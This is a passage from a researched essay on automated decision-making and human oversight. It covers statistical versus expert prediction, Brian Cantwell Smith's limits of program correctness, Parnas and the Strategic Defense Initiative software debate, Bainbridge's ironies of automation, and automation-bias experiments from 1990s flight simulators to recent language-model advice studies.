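People also have an important role in these studies. Dawes thought experts were good at choosing and recording the relevant facts but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors recorded what they saw in biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the details they had recorded did. This result partly fits the Dreyfus brothers' view, because the formula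 depended on doctors who could see what mattered in a biopsy, but it conflicts with the brothers' confidence in the expert's judgement of the whole case.

The two sides may conflict partly because they studied different skills. A chess player knows within hours whether she has won, and a driver knows at once whether he has skidded. An admissions committee waits years to learn how its students turned out and never learns about most of those it rejected. The life insurance underwriter in Clifford and colleagues' study got no such feedback. People probably can't develop the intuition the brothers described without learning the results of their decisions.

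Dawes also made a moral argument, almost the reverse of Weizenbaum's. At a fair in Los Angeles he overheard a young woman complain that a university had rejected her on the basis of "mere numbers", without an interview. "How can they possibly tell what I'm like?" she asked. Dawes answered that they couldn't, and that an interview wouldn't have helped, because it would have lasted half an hour while her grades recorded three and a half years of behaviour. He thought that choosing a less accurate method because it feels more humane cheats the people it is meant to serve.

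Each argument suits some decisions better than others. Dawes's argument works well if everyone agrees on what to predict. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with parole in Pennsylvania, where accuracy matters a great deal to prisoners who would not reoffend. But whether to release someone also depends on how much risk the public should bear for that person's freedom, and records of past prisoners cannot settle that.

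Questions about values can sometimes be separated from questions about facts. In the 1970s, Denver was arguing about which bullets its police should use. The researchers Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on those aims. The policymakers could not agree on how much each aim should count, so the researchers suggested equal weights. The city council accepted the resulting choice, a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the one in use and was less likely to cause serious injury. A formula combined the ratings, but the decision to weight the aims equally was itself a moral judgement.

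### The broken leg

Meehl described the main exception to his own findings. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but we then learn that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would stick with the formula. The broken leg is decisive, but such an event is too rare for anyone to have included it in the formula.

This example is persuasive because a broken leg is easy to verify and almost settles the question. Most reasons for overruling a formula are weaker. Suppose a formula that approves or refuses loans is right in 80 of 100 cases and an officer overrules it in ten. If she is no better than chance at spotting its errors, the formula was right in about eight of those ten. She corrects two mistakes and makes eight new ones, so the number of correct decisions falls from 80 to about 74. She improves the results only if the formula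 was wrong in more than half of the cases she overrules. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians tend to find too many exceptions.

A formula's mistakes are also easy to notice. A veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using a formula for diagnosing neurosis and psychosis because it made "obvious errors", although Dawes knew of no psychologist who had been shown to do better at the task. Making exceptions to a formula can also harm people whom nobody is thinking about. If a university admits someone with a low score because of a special talent, it rejects someone with a higher score, who might have an equally impressive talent that nobody looked for.

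Some exceptions are decisive but hard to verify. A thief with a stolen card could have told American Express the same story as the father of the premature baby. The broken-leg example therefore supports letting people overrule a formula because of facts they can check, but gives much weaker support for letting them do so whenever a case feels different.

### After the rules

The critics of the 1980s were mainly attacking programs whose rules people had written. Many AI systems now learn from data. A developer supplies examples, such as past loan applications and whether the borrowers repaid, and a training procedure adjusts a neural network (a large set of connected numerical units) until its outputs fit the examples. Nobody has to state the rules, so the objection that a program is limited to the rules an expert can state no longer applies to these systems.

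The Dreyfus brothers thought learning networks fitted their account of skill better than rules did, but they doubted that a network would generalise as a person would. *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (Dreyfus and Dreyfus, 1992) retells a legend about an army that trained a network to find tanks hidden among trees. The network did well until the researchers took new photographs. They had taken all the original pictures with tanks on a sunny day and those without on a cloudy one, so the network had learned to detect shadows. The brothers also warned that two networks could agree on every training case and give completely different answers to new ones. Networks now generalise far better than they did in 1992, but a lender still can't assume that a system that did well on ordinary applicants will do well on unusual ones.

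Large language models, which learn from text, have somewhat weakened Winograd and Flores's argument. A model can read an applicant's letter about sailing around the world and connect it with danger, although nobody wrote a rule about sailing. But people still choose what information the system gets and what counts as a right answer. A system trained to predict repayment won't learn whether the loans helped the borrowers. It also still can't use a fact that nobody has given it, such as the broken leg.

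Collins's argument still largely holds. Someone who asks a language model for advice still decides what to mention and whether the answer makes sense, though she may find it harder to notice her own contribution than a doctor who had to answer MYCIN's questions one at a time. Weizenbaum's moral argument is unaffected and becomes more important as machines improve.

If expertise comes from experience, AI may erode the ways in which people have traditionally developed expert intuition. Rousse and Scapini considered this problem in the *Journal of Expertise* in 2026, following an accountant called Maya as she learns to build business systems with AI. They propose rebuilding apprenticeship, partly by having novices use AI under human mentors in ways that add to their experience instead of replacing it, though they call this answer exploratory. A firm has little immediate reason to pay for such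 training if a machine can already do a novice's work, but it may later need people with enough experience to recognise a broken leg.

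## Can anyone know that a decision program is correct?

Even if knowledge engineers could write down an expert's judgement perfectly, an organisation that wanted to skip human review would still need a reason to trust the program. In the 1980s some computer scientists hoped to prove mathematically that a program was correct. Brian Cantwell Smith, who worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) that such a proof cannot show that a program will do what people want. He wrote the paper for a congress of doctors who campaigned against nuclear war, and it opens with an account of a false alarm.

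### The moonrise at Thule

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, indicated that a large number of Soviet missiles were heading for the United States. In fact the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar signals back, which the system's designers had not foreseen.

An informal conference used common sense to assess the threat. International tension was not particularly high, the system was new, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. A massive attack seemed very unlikely, so the United States did not retaliate. The radar could not detect the level of international tension or Khrushchev's whereabouts.

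Smith took the story from newspaper reports cited in a later book, and his account doesn't show how close anyone came to ordering a counter-attack. The Thule system was decision support, because people still chose how to respond. Smith was more worried about proposals for computers that would decide within seconds whether to launch missiles, leaving nobody time to consider where Khrushchev was.

### What a proof leaves out

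Before designers write a program, they need a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world the program will deal with. A model of traffic, for example, might include how much metal a car contains and how long it takes to cross a junction. They then write a formal specification, which describes what the program should achieve, and the program itself, which sets out the steps. In Smith's example of a milk round, the specification might require one delivery to each shop by the shortest total route, while the program would tell the driver to go four blocks north, turn right and stop at the grocer's.

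A proof of correctness shows that any machine that follows the program will satisfy the specification. Things can still go wrong in two ways. First, the specification may not express what people want. Suppose a programmer wants to split a number into two factors and specifies only that the two answers must multiply to give the original number. Given 14, a program could answer 1 and 14 and still be proved correct. If the programmer adds that neither answer may be 1, the program could answer −1 and −14.

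The model may also not fit the world. Both the specification and the program are written in the model's terms, so a proof that they agree cannot reveal anything the model omits. Some traffic lights detect waiting vehicles by their metal and can miss bicycles, which contain too little. The model at Thule left out the moon, and Smith saw no reason to think that a proof would have revealed the omission. He wanted computer scientists to call what these proofs establish "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

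The same limit applies to a scorecard. If a lender declines applicants below 110 points and accepts those with 140 or more, a proof could show that its program follows these rules for every possible applicant, which would rule out errors such as declining someone with exactly 110. But it would not show that people with 140 points repay their loans.

A longer specification would help only up to a point. Smith imagined trying to write a contract with a supplier that would guarantee a satisfactory refrigerator. The buyer might specify the temperature, size, cost and power consumption, but would probably not think to say that the refrigerator must not fling objects across the room when someone opens the door. People who read contracts fill such gaps with common sense, which the programs of the time did not have.

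Smith still saw value in proofs, because trying to construct one forces programmers to state their model explicitly, which often exposes mistakes. In his day, proofs covered programs of at most several hundred lines, while planners expected missile defence to need at least ten million. Researchers have since proved much larger programs consistent with their specifications, but these proofs don't show that the specifications are right. Nancy Leveson, an American specialist in software safety, made the same point in a 2020 column quoted by the blogger egdaylight, writing that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements". On her view, a proof would not address the main cause of these accidents.

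### Computers in command

The argument became a public dispute because the American military was planning to use AI in battle. In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the Department of Defense, published *Strategic Computing*, a plan for developing machine intelligence and applying it to defence. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, the agency's managers doubted that they could persuade Congress to support a general research programme, so they built their case around three military systems. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Rosenberg, 1988) listed them as autonomous land vehicles, an aid for pilots and battle management for aircraft carriers. Battle management means using incoming reports to work out what is happening in a battle and which forces should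 respond.

For the longer term, the plan suggested that the armed forces "might launch completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack, according to a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*. The agency spent over $1 billion on the programme between 1983 and 1993, according to War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence.

In 1984 Smith assessed the plan with the computer engineer Severo Ornstein and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman for Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group concerned about military uses of computing. They argued that AI systems, like other computer systems, may act inappropriately in situations that nobody anticipated, and therefore opposed using them for decisions that could have devastating consequences. This objection was narrower than Weizenbaum's, because it concerned unforeseen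 errors and would no longer apply if someone could rule them out. *Strategic computing at DARPA*, a review in the *Communications of the ACM*, judged the programme more favourably, as ambitious and perhaps overscheduled "but basically sound".

### Parnas resigns

A second military project attracted more attention. In March 1983 President Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars, was to detect incoming missiles and shoot them down, partly from space. In 1985 its managers set up a panel of nine scientists to advise on the computing. One of them was David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for more than eight years on programs for military aircraft. He resigned on 28 June.

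Parnas sent eight short essays with his resignation and published them as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985). He first explained why software is less reliable than other engineering products. A bridge bends a little more under a little more weight, so tests at a few loads help predict how it will behave at the loads in between. Software lacks this continuity, so a program can handle a thousand cases properly and fail on the next because it takes an untested path. Software becomes reliable through use, as people find mistakes and programmers correct them. Parnas had seen debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam.

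The designers of a missile defence system would have to guess how enemy missiles and decoys would behave, and the enemy could change that behaviour when it attacked. Part of the system might already be out of action. The war might last about an hour, too short to repair the program, and nobody could test it realistically beforehand. Parnas concluded that even if the software happened to work, nobody could have good reason to believe in advance that it would.

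Parnas did not think AI would help. In his view, the rules that experts supplied were inconsistent and incomplete, and developers added another whenever a case went wrong, much as the MYCIN team had done. He trusted the resulting programs even less than ordinary badly structured software, because "one never knows when the program will fail". He also saw no experts for a missile defence program to copy, since he doubted that anyone could reliably tell a warhead in flight from a decoy.

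Parnas was less convincing about XCON, the one expert system he said everybody cited. He had read that it was a "maintenance nightmare" and thought good conventional software could replace it. The maintenance complaint is plausible, since XCON's rules needed constant changes, but Digital's own attempts at a conventional program had failed. Experts could also check XCON's output, and developers could correct it after each mistake, advantages that missile defence would lack.

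Other members of the panel thought that Parnas had given up too soon. They told the Los Angeles Times that the panel existed to explore problems and try to solve them (*Doubting Consultant Quits 'Star Wars' Panel*). In December Parnas told a congressional committee that the software would be vulnerable to catastrophic failure (Gordon, 1985, *Scientist Assails 'Star Wars' Plan*).

### The case for a decentralised defence

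The remaining members, who called themselves the Eastport Study Group, published their answer, *Summer Study 1985*, that month. The group conceded much to Parnas. It accepted that software of this size would contain errors, that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, and that neither AI nor program proofs would be sufficient. It also judged the contractors' designs it had reviewed infeasible. The contractors had chosen the sensors and weapons first and treated the software as something to add later.

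But the group thought a different design could work. The contractors had assumed the whole system would share one detailed picture of the battle and coordinate every shot. The group proposed instead to divide the defence into small battle groups of satellites, each able to choose its own targets from what its sensors detected. Two battle groups would sometimes shoot at the same missile, but in preliminary simulations, satellites that chose their targets independently needed only about 20 per cent more shots to destroy the same number of missiles. The software would be simpler, and an error in one battle group would not spread to the others.

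The design was also meant to solve the problem of testing. Nobody had tested the American nuclear force as a whole either, but each missile worked independently. If one type of missile hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could expect about 80 per cent of those missiles to do so in a war. The Eastport group wanted to draw conclusions about the whole defence in the same way, by testing individual battle groups.

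This inference depends on the battle groups failing for unrelated reasons. Suppose there are 100 of them and each works in 80 per cent of tests. If their failures are independent, about 80 will work in an attack, and it's extremely unlikely that fewer than 60 will. Suppose instead that they all share a mistaken assumption about decoys, which makes every group fail in one attack out of five and none fail in the other four. Tests of a single battle group would show 80 per cent in both cases, so they could not distinguish between them.

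The false alarm set off by the moonrise at Thule was this kind of error, because every radar built on the same model would have raised it. The Eastport group wanted different suppliers to build different parts, so that they would be less likely to repeat each other's mistakes. It also called for research into whether separate teams of programmers tend to make the same mistakes. This would only partly solve the problem, because suppliers who relied on the same wrong intelligence about Soviet missiles would still make the same error.

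The group also relied heavily on simulation. It thought some coordination was worth keeping, such as preventing too many warheads from converging on one area, but admitted that this would be hard to test directly. Smith objected that a simulation is itself based on a model, so it cannot test whether that model fits the world. The group's plan partly answered this objection by connecting real sensors and weapons to the simulators and having "red teams" invent attacks. Real sensors can expose false assumptions about sensors, but a red team can try only the attacks it thinks of.

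Parnas and the Eastport group disagreed partly about how well the defence had to work. Parnas took Reagan's goal literally, so he demanded extremely high confidence. The Eastport group thought it would be enough if, by the first decade of the 2000s, no Soviet planner could be reasonably sure that an attack would succeed. A defence that nobody fully trusted might still deter an attack, so both sides could be right by their own standards. Parnas also pointed out that everyone in the group stood to profit if the programme continued. That is a reason to check the group's claims carefully, but it doesn't make the design worse. The disagreement was never settled by experience because nobody built the system, as Jacky notes in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*.

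The group wrote that each battle group could need permission from the command authority before it fired, as a centralised system would. It also suggested that a purely defensive force might need less human control than nuclear missiles. If the moon were mistaken for an attack, a defensive weapon that fired at it would waste ammunition, but a counter-attack could start a nuclear war.

### Nobody proves that people are correct

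A more general reply is that human decisions have no proof of correctness either. A bank that required such proof could not use loan officers any more than it could use a program. Smith accepted this, and argued that because people also reason from partial models, a person with only seconds to decide whether to launch missiles should worry us as much as a computer would. We call people reliable rather than correct, once they have shown good judgement for some time, and we expect them to depart from their instructions when a situation requires it. For example, a soldier who murders civilians can face a court martial even if he was following orders.

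Smith concluded that programs, like people, earn trust through experience in the situations where they will work, with room for them to fail. If a decision allows no such experience, he thought it may be better to slow it down. He suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to make weapons systems slower.

Human involvement can also cause errors. In another false alarm Smith described, an operator mounted a training tape that simulated a full-scale Soviet attack, and a backup computer happened to go into service with the tape on it. People briefly mistook the simulation for a real attack. Smith also mentioned the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Its designers had provided for operators to intervene, but the operators failed to act appropriately. The case for adding a person therefore depends on whether reviewers catch errors, a question Smith does not settle.

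### How far testing can go

Smith's argument rules out certainty that a decision program is correct, but firms seldom need certainty. Suppose a program has handled 1,000 cases without a mistake. If its true error rate were 0.3 per cent, it would have had only about a one in twenty chance of making none, so the rate is probably lower. A bank that processes 10,000 small loans can therefore expect fewer than 30 mistakes, and it may accept them. For a decision to launch nuclear missiles, one mistake would be too many, and no feasible number of tests would be enough.

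The calculation also assumes that later cases resemble the tested ones. Tests run with the moon below the horizon would not have revealed the fault at Thule, however many there were. A lender that tested its scorecard while jobs were plentiful has little evidence about how the scorecard will perform in a recession.

How serious this is depends on the field. Smith thought models worked best where the relevant objects and their properties are regular and well defined. His examples included warehouse stock, flight paths and bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood), which was one of MYCIN's subjects. Even so, he observed that the systems that land aircraft combine computers with people, because unforeseeable things happen. His argument therefore supports testing a program in the conditions where it will be used, and having people review its decisions when those conditions may have changed, but it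 does not support a general ban on automating decisions.

It is hard to know when circumstances have changed, because a program cannot report a fact that its model omits. People can see some warning signs from outside the program, such as a newly installed system, a new type of customer or an opponent who is trying to deceive it. A very unusual conclusion is another warning sign. At Thule, the conclusion that a massive attack was under way was unusual enough to make people stop and think, and they also had information that the radar lacked. A loan officer who sees only the facts that the program used is much less likely to notice that its model no longer fits.

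## Do people catch the machine's mistakes when they review its decisions?

If tests cannot show how a program will behave once circumstances change, an organisation can ask a person to watch for its mistakes. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why this may not work. She was a psychologist at University College London who studied the operators of automated industrial plants. She argued that designers see operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them the tasks they cannot automate. An operator then has to watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

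Taking over is harder for someone who has only been watching. Physical skills fade without use, and people remember how a plant behaves only if they keep applying the knowledge and seeing the results. Operators also need to know what the plant has been doing recently. Those who ran a plant by hand sometimes arrived up to half an hour before their shift to see how it was behaving, but an operator who steps in during an emergency doesn't have time for that. Bainbridge thought automated plants were relying on skills their operators had gained from manual work, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Eli Lilly's fermentation plant was in a similar position after Phil retired.

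Watching is difficult too. Laboratory studies had shown that even motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes made operators keep a log so that they would pay attention, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

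A further problem arises if a company installed the computer because it decides better than people do. Bainbridge concluded that in this case "the human monitor has been given an impossible task". The computer may weigh more factors than the operator can, and faster, so the operator cannot check each step. She can only decide whether the result looks acceptable, using the same judgement that the company considered inadequate.

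This conclusion is strongest for fast processes. Bainbridge thought people could be impressive problem solvers when they had enough time, and a loan officer can usually spend ten minutes on a file. But the loss of practice affects slow decisions too. If a scorecard settles the clear cases, officers see only the doubtful ones, and a new officer may never learn what an ordinary application looks like.

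A medical study from 2025 suggests that such losses can happen quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths called adenomas. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study did not assign doctors or patients at random, so a change in workload or in the patients could explain part of the fall.

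Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or giving them regular practice on a simulator. Operators of the most reliable systems might need the most training, because they would get the least practice at work. This is awkward for a company that automated to save money, and GMAC did the reverse, cancelling a training course after it installed ANALYST. *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues, 2012) reviewed three fields that depend heavily on technology and found that some of Bainbridge's ironies persisted.

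### Working with a fallible expert system

Early research on expert systems showed how reviewers could become too passive to catch mistakes. In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied technicians who used an expert system to find faults in an electromechanical device. The program directed the diagnosis, and the technicians made the observations it required and entered the results, much as doctors did with MYCIN. Trouble arose when an instruction was ambiguous, someone made an error, or the fault was beyond what the program could diagnose. Technicians who only followed the program's instructions had more difficulty than those who had their own idea of what was wrong and could steer the program back on track.

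This supports Harry Collins's argument that users do part of a program's work, and suggests that companies could not safely replace a skilled technician with someone who only types in readings. In a study published in 1991, Richard Will gave engineers a faulty expert system and found that they tended to accept its wrong answers.

The order in which people see the evidence also matters. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots to change a flight's route because of bad weather. One version of their program let pilots sketch routes on a map and calculated the consequences, such as fuel use. A second could also find a route that met limits the pilot had set. The third proposed a route before the pilot had tried anything.

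In one case the program proposed a poor route because it did not allow for uncertainty in the weather forecast. Pilots who saw this proposal at the start were more likely to accept it than pilots who had begun by exploring routes themselves. All the pilots had the weather information they needed to reject it. Seeing the proposal early seems to have influenced which alternatives pilots considered and how they read the forecast.

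### Missed events and wrong instructions

The best-known measurements come from an experiment that Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published in 1999. They studied automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to miss what it fails to report, when other evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a loan officer makes an error of omission if she overlooks a forged payslip because the program did not flag it. She makes an error of commission if she refuses an applicant on the program's advice although the file contradicts its reason.

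Skitka's *Automation*, a report to the American space agency NASA, describes the experiment. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a map and four gauges, and had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point or a gauge entered its red zone. There were 100 such events. Half the students also had a computer aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

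The aid failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The averages below are calculated from the scores in the report.

| Events | Errors with the aid | Errors without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid announced correctly | 4.97 | 16.15 |
| 6 that it failed to announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| 6 on which it gave a wrong instruction | 3.92 | About 0 |
| All 100 | 11.33 | 16.32 |

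Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it did not announce, compared with 3 per cent for students working alone. They also followed 65 per cent of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. They still made fewer errors overall than students working alone, because the aid prevented about eleven errors on ordinary events and introduced about six.

Human review looks less useful in the totals. If the aid had acted alone, it would have handled 88 events correctly, and the students who used it averaged 88.67. They made up for nearly six of its twelve failures, but they also got about five events wrong that it had announced correctly. A reviewer can correct some of a machine's mistakes and still add almost nothing, because she also makes mistakes where the machine was right. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* notes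 that full automation is often best for rigid tasks with a low chance of failure.

The students with the aid tracked no better with the joystick than those without it, and they found the experiment just as difficult, so there is little sign that they watched the gauges less in order to concentrate on the joystick. Those who said the aid let them hand over responsibility made more errors of both kinds. But Alberdi (2009) warned that the term "over-reliance" can mislead, because several mechanisms produce these errors. For example, someone may take silence from a usually reliable alarm as evidence that nothing is wrong, which is often sensible.

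Professionals make such errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit computer falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that they could check five other signs of fire. Nearly all the pilots shut the engine down, although they later wrote that the message alone would not be enough reason to do so. They may have acted partly because they preferred a needless shutdown to the risk of a real fire.

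A 2023 study of mammograms by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found that experience only partly protected radiologists from being misled by wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists classified 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, the least experienced group chose the correct category about 80 per cent of the time and the most experienced about 82 per cent. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 20 and 46 per cent.

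### Ignoring a machine that is right

Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In 1997 the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and the engineer Victor Riley distinguished four ways people deal with automation. Use is an operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, and disuse is neglecting it when it would help. Abuse is when designers or managers automate a task without enough regard for how this will affect the people who work with the system. Leaving operators with an arbitrary set of tasks, as Bainbridge described, is a good example.

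False alarms are a common reason people stop relying on automated systems. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 loan applications are fraudulent, and that a program flags 19 of them along with 2 per cent of the honest ones. The loan officer gets about 219 flags, of which only 19 are real. After dismissing ten false alarms in a row, she may begin to dismiss the rest without much thought, including some of the real fraud.

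People may also ignore automation to protect their own skills or interests. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift to stop operators from switching the process to manual. Running it manually may have been inefficient, but it would have kept the operators in practice. She also cited a study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators still made each decision themselves, and checking the computer added to their work.

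A person can do harm even when the machine has supplied correct information. On 3 July 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system recorded the sensor data, so the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could compare it with what the crew had said.

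The inquiry found that Aegis had worked properly. Its data showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification signal, but crew members had reported that it was descending towards them and that it had sent a signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and it launched the missiles only about seven minutes after the airliner took off. Fogarty blamed stress and what his report called "scenario fulfillment", meaning that people who expected an attack unconsciously made the information fit one.

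Aegis supplied information and the captain chose to fire, so the sailors were not reviewing a machine's decision. Their error was also the opposite of the one in Skitka's experiment, because they would have done better to believe the display. But the inquiry does not show that Aegis should have decided alone. A radar track cannot show what a pilot intends, and correct data can still be hard to read. To tell whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to compare altitude figures over time during a battle.

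### Warnings, colleagues and accountability

Skitka and her colleagues tested several simple remedies with another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers told one group, as usual, that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map. They told a second group that they must check, and explained automation bias to a third. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

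Neither the prompt nor a second person made a difference. Students with the usual training followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong instructions. Those ordered to check followed 3.31, which was not a statistically reliable improvement, while those taught about automation bias followed 2.59. None of the training reduced the number of unannounced events students missed. It may be easier to remember to question an instruction than to keep looking for a problem when nothing has happened.

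The co-pilots shared responsibility for watching the display but also had up to 75 multiplication problems to do, so the result is weak evidence about a colleague whose only task is to check. It is stronger evidence against the assumption that two busy people will catch twice as many mistakes as one. Each may leave the checking to the other or to the computer.

Making reviewers accountable has had mixed results as a remedy. *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability did not significantly improve performance, though pilots who already felt accountable did better. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, also by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996), reported the same association among students and commercial pilots, and those who felt accountable also checked the automation more often. The feeling may not have caused the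 checking, since conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more often. In a later experiment with students, published in 2000, Skitka's group reduced errors by holding participants accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

Asking reviewers to write down their reasons may achieve less. In two experiments, Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) required people to justify a random selection of their judgements. This made them less confident but no more accurate. The participants were not reviewing a machine's decisions, but the result gives offices reason not to treat a written justification as proof of careful thought.

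Accountability can even encourage the wrong behaviour, depending on what a manager punishes. If a loan officer approves a loan that the program recommended and the borrower defaults, she can blame the program, but if she approved it against the program's advice, the mistake is hers alone. She therefore has good reason to agree with the program whatever she thinks of the application.

Changing what reviewers see may help more. Skitka also gave participants written scenarios about an aircraft, a car and a nuclear power plant, in which a computer and conventional gauges disagreed. When the scenarios described both sources equally clearly and stated how reliable each was, participants showed no general preference for the computer. This suggests that people in the flight experiment followed bad instructions mostly because they did not look at the gauges, rather than because they disbelieved them.

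A bank could therefore display the evidence against a recommendation beside the recommendation, so the officer does not have to search for it. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, which compares Airbus and Boeing cockpits, found that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. Someone would still have to know which evidence the bank should display.

### Programs that criticise an answer

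Another approach is to let the person answer first. Stephanie Guerlain and colleagues tested this in 1999 with a program for identifying antibodies in blood, which laboratories must do before some transfusions. Medical technologists worked through test results on the screen and marked which antibodies they had ruled out. If someone ruled one out wrongly or skipped a standard check, the program displayed a warning that explained the problem. Otherwise it did not interrupt.

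Technologists with this help made fewer errors than those without it. The design addresses two of the earlier worries. A technologist keeps practising because she does the whole analysis, and the program's answer cannot influence her first reading of the evidence. But the design saves little labour, since a skilled person still works on every case. It would not have suited American Express, which wanted fewer people to handle more charges.

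Later researchers tried simpler ways to make people think before accepting advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several, including asking people to decide before they saw the computer's advice and making them wait for that advice. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than adding explanations did. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a firm that chooses software by user satisfaction may reject the safer version.

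### Advice from language models

Experiments with large language models have produced much the same results as those of the 1990s. In 2026 Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania reported three experiments in which 1,372 people solved reasoning problems that have a tempting wrong answer. Some could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set up to answer some problems correctly and others incorrectly. In the first experiment, people with the assistant were 25 percentage points more accurate than people without it when it was right, and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and also giving them feedback improved their performance but did not remove the assistant's effect on accuracy.

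Training does not stop people from missing the machine's mistakes either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues ran a trial in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a course on using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model, which they were free to reject. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, while the others scored 85 per cent.

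Language models differ from the aids in the older experiments. Skitka's program gave a brief instruction that students could check against a gauge in a second. A language model can give a fluent explanation for a wrong answer, and checking the answer may take longer than doing the work yourself. In a 2025 experiment with 308 people, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

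The evidence on answering first is less clear than the earlier studies suggested. Everett and colleagues tested a language model with 70 clinicians in 2025. Some saw the model's diagnosis before giving their own and others saw it afterwards, and both groups then received a comparison of the two opinions. Those who saw the model's diagnosis first scored 85 per cent and those who saw it afterwards scored 82 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Clinicians who used conventional reference sources scored 75 per cent. The model helped the clinicians, but they did not clearly improve on the 90 per cent it scored alone.

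These results may not contradict Layton and colleagues. Showing a model's answer first does little harm if the model is usually right, and comparing opinions may have made clinicians reconsider whether or not the model's answer came first. The pilots' problem arose when the program was wrong, and an average over mostly good advice can hide that problem.

People also fail to benefit from good advice. In a 2026 study, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models given the scenarios directly identified a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35 per cent of cases, no better than people who used other sources. Some of those using the models left important details out of their questions, and others did not take up a correct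 suggestion.

The main older finding therefore still holds: people often accept wrong advice even when they could have detected the mistake. How often they do so with current models is uncertain, because models change faster than researchers can publish. Better models will make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may become less alert to those that remain.

### From the laboratory to the office

Error rates from experiments do not transfer directly to a working office. In Skitka's experiment, the aid failed about every five or six minutes. If a loan program is wrong once in 200 cases and each review takes six minutes, an officer reviews a wrong decision about once in 20 hours of work. She would probably be less alert than Skitka's students. But the students had learned the task that day and took part for course credit, while an officer may have years of experience and know that a wrong refusal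 will hurt someone.

Experiments also leave out much of what determines how people review decisions at work. An officer may have a quota, or need a supervisor's signature to overrule the program but not to agree with it. She may learn from colleagues that the program handles self-employed applicants badly. Some laws now require human review, but an hour-long experiment cannot show what reviewers will do after two years in the job.

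Some workplace reviewers have caught many mistakes, as XCON's supervisors at Digital did in 1980. Mistakes there were easier to catch because they were frequent and an experienced person could usually recognise one.

Child protection is a harder test, because nobody can be sure at the time whether a child is in danger. *Research summary* (Gupta, 2020) discusses a study by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova of workers who screened calls about possible abuse or neglect. The workers saw a computer's score for the risk to the child and decided whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the system show some wrong scores, which let the researchers study real mistakes instead of planted ones.

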